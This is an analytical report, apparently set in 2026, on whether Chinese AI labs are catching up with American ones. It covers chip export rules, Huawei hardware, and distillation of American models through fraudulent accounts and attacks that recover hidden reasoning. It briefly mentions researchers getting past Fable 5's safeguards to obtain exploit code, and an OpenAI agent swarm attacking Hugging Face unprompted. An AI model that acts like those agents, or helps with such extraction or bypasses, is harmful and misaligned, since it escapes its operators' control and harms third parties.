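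The third weakness is legal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. A company facing large losses could argue in court that the bureau lacks that authority.

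Businesses reacted before any of this was settled. The Information reported that Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries. The Reuters story in The Business Times includes both reports.

ChinaTalk estimates that each tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops will delay the growth of China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. To cause the six-month delay in ChinaTalk's title, the rule would have to stop roughly half. ChinaTalk is unsure whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, now that President Trump has pressed Nvidia's board into reinstating its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had stepped down during a scandal over diverted chips. Rhodium expects an inconsistent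 policy, somewhere between strict and loose controls. It calculates that strict enforcement, including an end to smuggling and H200 sales, would widen the American compute lead in 2027 from six times to twelve times. By 2030 the lead would be five to seventeen times, depending on how many chips China can make itself. A lead in compute does not translate directly into a lead of some number of months in capability, because followers can copy what leaders have already worked out.

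### The reported delays to GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

Reuters reported the delays to GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4, but its evidence is uneven. Two unnamed people confirmed that Z.ai had missed its November date for GLM-5.5, but only one of them gave the reasons and the new estimate of the first quarter of 2027 or later. The estimate for K4, around the middle of 2027, also comes from one person. Neither company responded to Reuters. VOA's later story repeats the Reuters account, so it doesn't add a second confirmation.

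The rule can't be the main reason Z.ai missed its date, because it took effect only on November 19. Reuters' source partly blamed American safeguards against distillation, and expected the rule to cause further delay. The K4 estimate is a forecast that assumes Moonshot loses all its overseas compute. K2, K2.5 and K3 came out about six months apart. At that pace K4 would come out in January 2027, so a release in the middle of that year would be about five months late.

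Part of the account matches public information. Z.ai planned GLM-5.5 with roughly 3 trillion parameters but instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion. A chip shortage could explain the change, but so could a failed training run. Moonshot has been trying to rent more compute in Europe, as CNBC had separately reported, but doing so would not avoid the rule, which also applies there.

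Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers, which train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. The rule may therefore change which Chinese laboratory leads before it has any effect on how far China is behind.

### Chinese-made chips

Huawei's Ascend 950 is China's strongest AI chip. This is how Epoch AI compares the version with faster memory, the 950DT, with Nvidia's B300.

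| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic at 4-bit precision (quadrillion operations a second) | 2 | 13.5 | 6.75 times |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 4 | 8 | 2 times |
| Price | about $20,000 (assumed) | about $40,000 | |
| Arithmetic per dollar | | | 3.4 times |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | | | none |

The 950DT is also only about half as fast as the H100 at 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. Huawei is more competitive at linking chips. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 of them at high speed, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, making up for weaker chips by using more of them.

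Huawei's bigger problem is how few chips it can make. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Measured by performance, Huawei's chips would equal 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's would equal 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's total. The bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips are a version that uses slower memory, and many of the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

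Some chips counted as domestic contain foreign-made parts. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. ChinaTalk includes those chips in China's 904,000 H100-equivalents of homegrown compute, but Huawei can't replace all of them from Chinese factories.

Serving users is easier for Chinese chips than training models. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that these chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. DeepSeek adapted V4 to run on Huawei's chips. Huawei designed the slower-memory Ascend 950 for the stage when a model reads the user's text, which depends less on memory speed than writing the answer does.

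The best evidence on training comes from Meituan, which says it trained a model with one trillion parameters, apparently LongCat 2.0, on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible. If the chips were as fast as the 910C, the cluster would equal 38,000 H100s and could on paper repeat V3's final training run in about three days. It is unclear how much of that speed Meituan could use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", and chips that wait for data or crash during a run deliver much less than their rated speed.

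Kyle Chan expects the performance gap to widen in the near term as laboratories move to Chinese hardware, with those that have already adapted having an advantage. But he thinks the move could leave China less exposed to American restrictions in the long run. Huawei has brought forward its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027, according to ServerNews.

### Making scarce chips go further

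Limited compute and capital have pushed Chinese companies to become more efficient, as Chan told a House committee in April. The two best-known methods for doing so reduce different parts of the work.

The mixture-of-experts design reduces arithmetic by using only some of a model's parameters on each pass. DeepSeek's R1 used about an eighteenth of them, so it needed about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a model of the same size that used them all. The true saving is smaller, because a model that used all its parameters could probably match R1's quality with fewer of them.

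Mixture-of-experts reduces the arithmetic a model does but not the memory it takes up, since any parameter might be needed next. It therefore doesn't ease Huawei's worst shortage, which is memory. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2,800 gigabytes, which would require 22 of Huawei's slower-memory Ascend 950 chips at 128 gigabytes each.

Sparse attention reduces the computation needed to process long texts. Normally a model compares each token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the length. For 100,000 tokens, that is about 5 billion comparisons each time the model does it. Comparing each token with only 2,000 earlier ones would take about 200 million, or 25 times fewer. The real gain is smaller because the model must first select the 2,000 that matter and also does plenty of other arithmetic. Chat messages of a few hundred words gain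 almost nothing, but coding agents can gain a lot because they reread long records at every step.

Z.ai makes the boldest recent claim for efficient design, saying that GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models with two to three trillion. That would cut the memory needed by about two-thirds or more, but the comparison comes from Z.ai, which sells the model.

These methods help China keep pace only if American laboratories don't also use them, but Chinese developers publish many of them. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that compute alone should leave China about 13 months behind, although the measured lag is six and a half months. The organization attributes the difference to distillation rather than efficient design.

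### Electricity, talent and data

Electricity may favour China, which can build power stations faster than the United States can. Heffernan writes in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as America in 2025, and that Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. Cheap, plentiful power also lets Huawei run large numbers of inefficient chips. Heffernan concludes that energy will decide the contest.

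His own figures make that hard to believe for the next few years. He estimates that the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use at most a tenth of China's data-centre capacity, and Horinger's power use supports this. It draws 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, so at the same rate Huawei's entire 2026 output would need about 1.8 gigawatts. China already has more than 24 gigawatts of data centres, so extra power can't make up for the shortage of chips. Nvidia's newest chips also do about 2.5 times as much work per unit of electricity, according to Xataka. Electricity could matter more by slowing the Americans. If the shortfall that Morgan Stanley predicts leaves finished Nvidia chips waiting for a grid connection, the gap will narrow even if China doesn't increase its own chip production.

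Talent is a Chinese strength. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and more of them are staying to work there. But a first degree doesn't show where someone works now. In May 2025, before most of the models in this comparison came out, Recorded Future judged that China's supply of AI talent was improving but still insufficient. Good researchers probably explain much of the efficiency described above, but they need chips to test their ideas, so a shortage of compute wastes some of their ability.

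Luong argues that data can help Chinese laboratories keep pace. Chinese factories use AI on a large scale, and their machines produce data that nobody else has, which developers can use to improve their next models. Beijing formally treats data as a factor of production and lets companies list it on their balance sheets. American chip controls do little to stop any of this, particularly when open models need less compute to run.

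The argument is strongest for robots and industrial software. Data from a production line is unlikely to help much with the coding, mathematics and hacking tests on which Chinese models trail. A factory that runs an open-weight model on its own server also need not share any data with the developer. The laboratories have worked hardest to collect a different kind of data, the output of stronger American models. Reuters' source said that Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's models when Anthropic and OpenAI made the output of theirs harder to get.

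## Estimating how much was learned from American models

Chinese laboratories have stayed closer to the frontier than one would expect from their supply of chips. American officials and companies attribute much of this to distillation of American models. If they are right, China's progress depends on access to those models, and better safeguards could slow it.

### Ordinary and disputed uses

In distillation, developers put many questions to a strong "teacher" model and train a "student" model to imitate its answers. The student can also learn from the teacher's reasoning, or from its judgments about which of several answers is better, according to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. The technique is at least a decade old, as Toner (2026) cites a 2015 paper on it.

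Laboratories routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission. OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic has a similar rule. Anthropic also doesn't sell Claude in China. A Chinese laboratory that trains a rival model on Claude's answers therefore breaks Anthropic's terms. Distillation itself is not illegal, however, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times.

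The US government argues that covert, industrial-scale distillation can amount to theft of intellectual property. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions would be "on the table" in such cases. American commerce officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu the same month. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments.

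CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that artists, authors and publishers are suing American companies for training on copyrighted work. Those lawsuits don't excuse a Chinese company for breaking a contract, but they do make it harder for American companies to argue that training on other people's output is always wrong.

### Anthropic's figures

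The most detailed numbers come from two Anthropic reports. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on February 23, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's response. In September, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger figures and accused seven Chinese laboratories.

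| Laboratory | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period in September report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | not accused | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
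| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | |
| SenseTime | not accused | no count | |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges. The totals don't show which laboratory relied on Claude most, because they cover different periods. Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day and Moonshot about 250,000.

Anthropic's count for Alibaba grew quickly. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic reported 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. If both counts are complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came in the next eight weeks, or about 2.2 million a day. That rate is possible, since Anthropic put the peak at nearly 3 million a day, but Anthropic may also have attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after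 writing the letter.

Many of these exchanges were not training examples. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to help build software for developing models, and that Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers. Moonshot allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days and kept at least some of the results for training.

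Outsiders can't check the figures, because only Anthropic has the records. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips. In February it argued that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on what laboratories extract from American models, and so is not evidence that the controls have failed.

### OpenAI, the US agencies and Reuters

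OpenAI made similar accusations to Congress in February, focusing on DeepSeek. On September 30, its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a July campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, the steps a model works through before it answers. OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users and said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

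The US government made the strongest claims. On September 8 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. They also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way.

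The agencies said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) found no direct evidence in the advisory of state direction. Reuters found that Chinese policy encourages distillation for industry, but that government documents contain no instruction to distil American models.

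Two of the agencies' claims need care. According to SecureWorld, they said DeepSeek's campaign contributed to the training of V3 and R1, and they listed GPT-5 among its targets. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1, so data from it can only have contributed to later versions. The agencies also said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, as Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had alleged in July. Anthropic's September report doesn't confirm this. According to the report, Moonshot's traffic went overwhelmingly to the older Opus models, and the only attempt it describes to collect data from Fable was by Z.ai, which gave up.

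Reuters based its investigation on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, many of them public. In one April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In an earlier review of more than 80 papers and patents, Reuters found military researchers doing similar work (Military Times, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, 2026). One army unit used GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries.

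These documents are the easiest evidence for outsiders to check, and they show that distilling American models is common in China. They provide much less evidence about the flagship models, because most of the work they describe involved small models or narrow tasks.

### What the Chinese side says

Moonshot denies that it built K3 by distillation. It told China's National Business Daily in July that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the agencies' allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies answered requests for comment. China has argued that American firms use distillation too.

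Moonshot's explanation and the accusation could both be true. A model's architecture determines how efficiently it learns and runs, and developers choose most of it before pre-training. Distillation mainly supplies data for post-training. A better architecture would help K3 learn more from any data, including Claude's answers. Moonshot could answer the accusation more directly by disclosing where K3's post-training data came from.

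### Whether the amounts are large enough

DeepSeek's own work indicates how much data is needed for distillation. In January 2025 it trained several smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples that R1 had produced. The smaller models became good at reasoning, although none matched R1. Narrower projects need far less data. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples to improve a Qwen model.

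Anthropic's September figure for Alibaba is 190 times the 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's project. The figure for Moonshot is 29 times that number, and the figure for DeepSeek is 15 times. Z.ai processed 770,609 exchanges containing Claude's reasoning in ten days in June, almost as many as the examples in DeepSeek's project. But the 150,000 DeepSeek exchanges in the February report are less than a fifth of 800,000, too few to explain much of a flagship model's capability.

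When a model works as an agent, one training example also spans many exchanges. If a coding job takes 50 exchanges, Moonshot's 23 million come to 460,000 jobs, and Moonshot would have discarded the failed ones. That is still a large set for post-training, though it would be small for pre-training, which uses trillions of tokens. The agencies' "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" suggests about 1,000 tokens per exchange, which would put the total for all the exchanges Anthropic counted at about 190 billion tokens.

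The amounts are therefore large enough to matter for post-training, but they don't show how much the models improved. Anthropic says its own research produced large gains with fewer exchanges than the laboratories took, but its reports don't give the size of those gains.

80,000 Hours estimates that compute alone should leave China 13 months behind, but the measured lag is six and a half months. The difference, also six and a half months, suggests an upper limit on the gain from distillation. Distillation can account for only part of that difference, which includes the effects of everything other than compute, such as published research, skilled engineers and efficient designs.

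The lag has also changed little while reported distillation has grown. Epoch AI's average was seven months for 2023 to 2025, and CAISI's two estimates for 2026 were eight and six. If distillation were the main reason China kept up, a twelvefold rise in reported exchanges should have narrowed the gap noticeably. But Anthropic may have become better at finding the traffic, or China might have fallen further behind without distillation.

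A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, and the evidence fits their view better.

### What a student model can learn

To test how much a student model gains from seeing a teacher's hidden reasoning, OpenAI trained two copies of the same model on a teacher's work in coding and defensive security. One copy saw the exact reasoning, while the other saw only what ordinary customers see, including summaries of the reasoning. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the copy with the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of training. After further training, it did better only when both copies could use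 the most computing power tested, and the other copy did better when they had less.

OpenAI concluded that hiding the reasoning can limit how much hacking ability a student picks up. But the results suggest that a laboratory with good training of its own can recover much of what it loses by seeing only ordinary answers. Both students learned from the teacher, so the study doesn't show how a model would do without a teacher.

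Anthropic and The Decoder disagree about whether distilled skills spread to other subjects. Anthropic found that a student model can gain dangerous abilities even when the teacher's answers contain little about them, because general reasoning carries over. The Decoder suggested the opposite for Kimi K3, whose hacking scores were well below its general ones. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have had few examples to learn from. If Anthropic is right, a distilled K3 should have picked up more hacking ability, so its weak scores are poor evidence of distillation. Moonshot may just have given hacking little attention.

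It is harder to estimate how much GLM-5.3 learned from American models. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at developing exploits, but Anthropic has seen no attempt to distil Mythos Preview, so Z.ai must have got the ability some other way. Anthropic says Z.ai built hacking exercises from public data on software flaws, had another American laboratory's top model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the answers. Z.ai described its method differently.

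According to Interconnects, the company wrote that "scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3". It kept GLM-5.2's pre-trained base and credited "more environments, more diverse tasks, and more compute". An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a code repository with tests, where a model attempts a task and software checks the result. Reinforcement learning then makes successful behaviour more likely.

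Interconnects takes this as evidence that distillation is not the main factor, because a laboratory can't copy environments, or the systems for running them at scale, from another model's answers. It adds that American data companies sell to Chinese laboratories, which may be buying many of the same environments that American laboratories use.

Z.ai's statement doesn't rule out distillation, though, because laboratories also use distilled data in post-training. Anthropic says Z.ai used Claude to write tasks, supply solutions and judge answers. A laboratory could build thousands of environments itself and still save months by having a stronger model do that work. The unchanged base model shows only that Z.ai didn't need a new pre-training run to make large gains.

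### Can a follower take the lead?

After DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it is "(relatively) easy to copy something that you know works" and extremely hard to do something new (Mint, *Why Chinese AI has stunned the world*). Many people conclude that a laboratory that learns from the leader can follow it but never pass it.

The argument rests on timing and quality. A student model can't learn from a teacher model until it has access to it, and leading laboratories use their best models internally before selling them. The follower then needs time to collect answers, train on them and release the result. According to Anthropic, MiniMax shortened one of these steps by redirecting nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, but it couldn't start before the release. A student trained only to imitate will also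 tend to copy the teacher's mistakes. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers similarly warned that relying heavily on distillation, their own method, could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

The point about timing is stronger than the one about quality, because a laboratory doesn't have to copy everything. Suppose a teacher solves a programming task 40% of the time and the laboratory can check each answer by running the code. If it asks five times, the chance of getting at least one correct answer is

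1 − 0.6^5 ≈ 0.92

If the laboratory keeps only the correct answers, its training data will be much better than the teacher's typical work, and the student may become more reliable than the teacher on such tasks. This works best where software can check the answers, as in coding and mathematics, and poorly in areas like legal advice.

A student model can also learn from several teachers. The American agencies listed 18 models that Moonshot had allegedly distilled. A student that learned coding from one and data analysis from another could be better overall than either. Reinforcement learning can then improve the student further, because the environment rewards any solution that works, including one that no teacher has produced.

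K3's first place in Arena's front-end coding ranking shows that a Chinese model can beat every American one at a particular skill, but no Chinese model has yet led the broad indexes. That could be because labs that learn from American models can't overtake them, or because Chinese labs are short of chips, which would hold back even a lab whose work was entirely original.

### The safeguards of autumn 2026 as a test

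American companies have recently made distillation harder, which may show how much Chinese laboratories depended on it. Anthropic now gives customers summaries of Claude's reasoning, and it added further protection with Fable 5.1 in September. OpenAI tested its defences with automated attacks meant to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November.

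These safeguards mostly protect the hidden reasoning. Customers still receive the final answers, and OpenAI's study suggests that a laboratory that trains well can gain a lot from those. Toner told the Senate that companies can't restrict the answers as tightly without hurting legitimate customers. The American agencies recommended that providers quietly give suspected distillers worse answers, but The Next Web pointed out that ordinary customers suspected by mistake would get them too.

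Early reports suggest the safeguards have had some effect. GLM-5.5 was delayed, Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's models, and a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed its development. But Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.4 both came out after Anthropic's September changes. Moonshot and Z.ai may have trained them on data they had already collected, so these releases are weak evidence either way.

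The new rule on rented chips makes the test harder to interpret, because it took effect two days after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. But a chip shortage mainly delays new pre-trained models, while a loss of distilled data should mainly weaken upgrades to existing ones. If post-training upgrades from several Chinese laboratories became smaller or less frequent, especially at companies that rent few chips abroad, that would be a strong sign that distillation mattered.

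If distillation was the main reason China kept up, the lag on held-out tests, currently six to eight months, should grow during 2027 toward the 13 months implied by 80,000 Hours' estimate. If the lag does not grow while the safeguards hold, the engineers who credit their own methods will have the better case. This test would not distinguish the two explanations if Chinese laboratories could get equally good data from Google and Meta.

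Testing the claim that followers can't overtake the leaders requires different evidence. A Chinese model would refute it by leading a broad set of held-out tests through the next round of American releases, or by showing an important new ability before any American model the public could use. Data collected before the new safeguards will probably help Chinese laboratories for some months, so models released in the second half of 2027 should be more informative than GLM-5.5.

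## Checking whether governments and companies have changed course

If Chinese models have changed the balance, governments, companies and investors should be doing things they would not otherwise have done. Speeches are poor evidence of this, because Americans talked about a race with China long before Chinese models were competitive. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument to 2017 and cites Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 warning to the Senate that regulation would put American firms behind Chinese ones. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." A Chinese model is more likely to have caused a decision if the decision came soon after the model's release and departed from what the people involved already wanted.

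### Share prices

On January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* calls this the biggest one-day loss in US stock market history. The release caused the drop because investors reasoned that if DeepSeek could train a leading model for $6 million, AI companies would need far fewer Nvidia chips.

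That figure covered only the final training run, and chip demand did not fall. Nvidia had regained the loss by the middle of 2025, and that October it became the first company worth $5 trillion. R1 changed investors' beliefs for a few months but had no visible effect on how many chips American companies bought.

Kimi K3 was less of a threat to Nvidia when it came out in July 2026. It is a very large model from a company short of chips, so its success suggested that demand for chips would grow. In autumn 2026, 80,000 Hours still described Nvidia's 2025 fall as the one-day record, so no company had lost as much in a day over K3. Share prices were also a poor gauge of the damage K3 might do, because Anthropic, one of its most direct competitors, was not yet publicly traded. OpenAI's price cuts two weeks after K3's launch are a better sign of pressure, although OpenAI credited them to efficiency.

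Investors have revalued the Chinese companies much more. Z.ai's market value rose about ninefold between its listing in January 2026 and July, before K3 came out.

### American open-weight models

American companies published model weights before they had serious Chinese rivals. Meta released the first Llama model in 2023 and Google released Gemma in 2024, so their programs are not a response to China.

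OpenAI's change of course is easier to connect to DeepSeek. The company had not published the weights of a large language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Eleven days after R1 came out, Sam Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, but that changing this was not its highest priority. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. A month earlier, President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for leading American open models, partly because such models could become global standards.

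These efforts have not yet produced a model that competes with the best Chinese ones, such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, probably for commercial reasons. If OpenAI published a model as good as K3.1 Pro, customers could run it instead of paying for GPT-6.2 Sol. Nvidia has the opposite incentive, since free models give people more reason to buy chips. UA.News reported in early December that Nvidia would expand its range of models and that Amazon had unveiled its own open-weight model.

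### Limits on using Chinese models

Several governments restricted DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app, while Australia, Taiwan and Texas barred it from government devices. R1's popularity prompted these bans, but the governments were mostly worried about where the app sends its users' data, as they had been with TikTok, so the bans are weak evidence of how capable the model was. Microsoft also distinguished the app from the model. It barred its employees from using DeepSeek's app but sold access to R1 on its own cloud.

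Washington has been more cautious about punishing the developers. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, as of September 2026 the Trump administration had not sanctioned Chinese companies accused of distilling American models or added them to the Entity List for it. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that Washington has to be careful because Beijing can restrict exports of rare earths, metals that American weapons makers need. In January, the administration had also agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, a year after R1 was said to show how dangerous Chinese competition was. Until the new rule on rented chips in November, trade bargaining seems to have influenced American policy at least as much as the quality of Chinese models did.

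### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government blocked foreign access to the best American model just as a strong Chinese model came out. People on both sides of the safety debate have since cited the coincidence in arguments about China.

Anthropic and the Commerce Department agree on the main facts. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12 the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. The company says it couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) independently reports the order and the shutdown.

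Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the restrictions on June 30, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He wrote that the models no longer needed a licence, even for a "deemed export", meaning the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

Chinese models did not cause the order. According to Anthropic, the government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on June 13, a day after the order. Anthropic argued that the danger was small because it found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, another Chinese model, and several older American models could identify the same flaws and write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion,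 but anyone could repeat the test on K2.7, because its developer doesn't control who uses it.

GLM-5.2 attracted attention while Fable 5 was unavailable. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported praise for the model from prominent people in Silicon Valley. It also quoted Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, who imagined Chinese military hackers laughing at Americans "cutting each other off left and right". Axios gave no user figures.

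Vercel's data suggest that few customers switched because of the shutdown. Chinese labs' share of spending there did not jump until July, after Fable 5 had returned, and Anthropic's share rose that month too. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the order, so hardly anyone depended on it. Customers could also still use Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 probably gained users because it was good and cheap.

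The episode could still have a lasting effect outside the United States, because foreign companies learned that Washington can cut off their access to an American model overnight. It can't do that with weights they have already downloaded. Customers who leave American models for that reason would be responding to American policy, whatever they think of Chinese models.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down

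On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons, neither of which involved China. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI. Amodei thought this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

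Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei said he wanted to leave enough time for safety work and for outsiders to check it, not to halt training.

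Under the plan, competition from China limits the second step. Amodei wrote that pacing "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian countries, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if the Americans slowed by more than that lead. He therefore asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China and stop smuggling, so that the lead would be "as large as possible".

The rule is easy to put into numbers. Suppose the lead is L months and American companies cut their speed to a fraction r of normal, while Chinese companies continue as before. After T months the Americans have given up (1 − r)T months of progress, so the lead runs out when

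T = L / (1 − r)

If American companies have a seven-month lead and slow to half speed while Chinese companies keep to the normal pace, the lead lasts 14 months. The Americans make seven months of normal progress in that time, so safety researchers gain seven months. At three-quarters speed the lead lasts 28 months, but the gain is still seven months. However gently the companies slow down, they can't gain more time than the length of their lead.

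Amodei thought "even an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk. By his own rule, gaining that time without Chinese cooperation would require a lead of 12 to 24 months, but the measured lead is six to eight months.

According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the idea was backed by the heads of rival American companies, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Altman said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. But there was no sign of a slowdown in the following months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, raised the top score on Epoch AI's index faster than the earlier trend.

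President Trump rejected the proposal, saying "Whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Leavy (2026) sided with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

### How large a lead would be enough?

Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI who studies AI policy in China, replied that nobody has said how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that the country should first get further ahead so that it could slow down comfortably, but none had a clear answer when she asked how far ahead was enough. She concluded that their policies imply "the larger, the better", which leaves no point at which slowing becomes acceptable.

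Qian argues that the obstacle is mostly psychological. Benchmarks have shown China behind for a year, but people in Washington keep finding other reasons to think it is winning, such as its electricity, its engineers, its data or the popularity of its open models. She says most of these have little to do with progress at the frontier. On talent, for example, she cites research finding that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. She also says Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries.

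Statements by American officials support her. In September Trump put the lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and gave this as a reason not to open up American technology to China. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put it at only six to nine months and argued that every month therefore counts. Both a long lead and a short one have been used as reasons to keep going. If Trump's figure were right, Amodei's rule would already allow a one-year slowdown.

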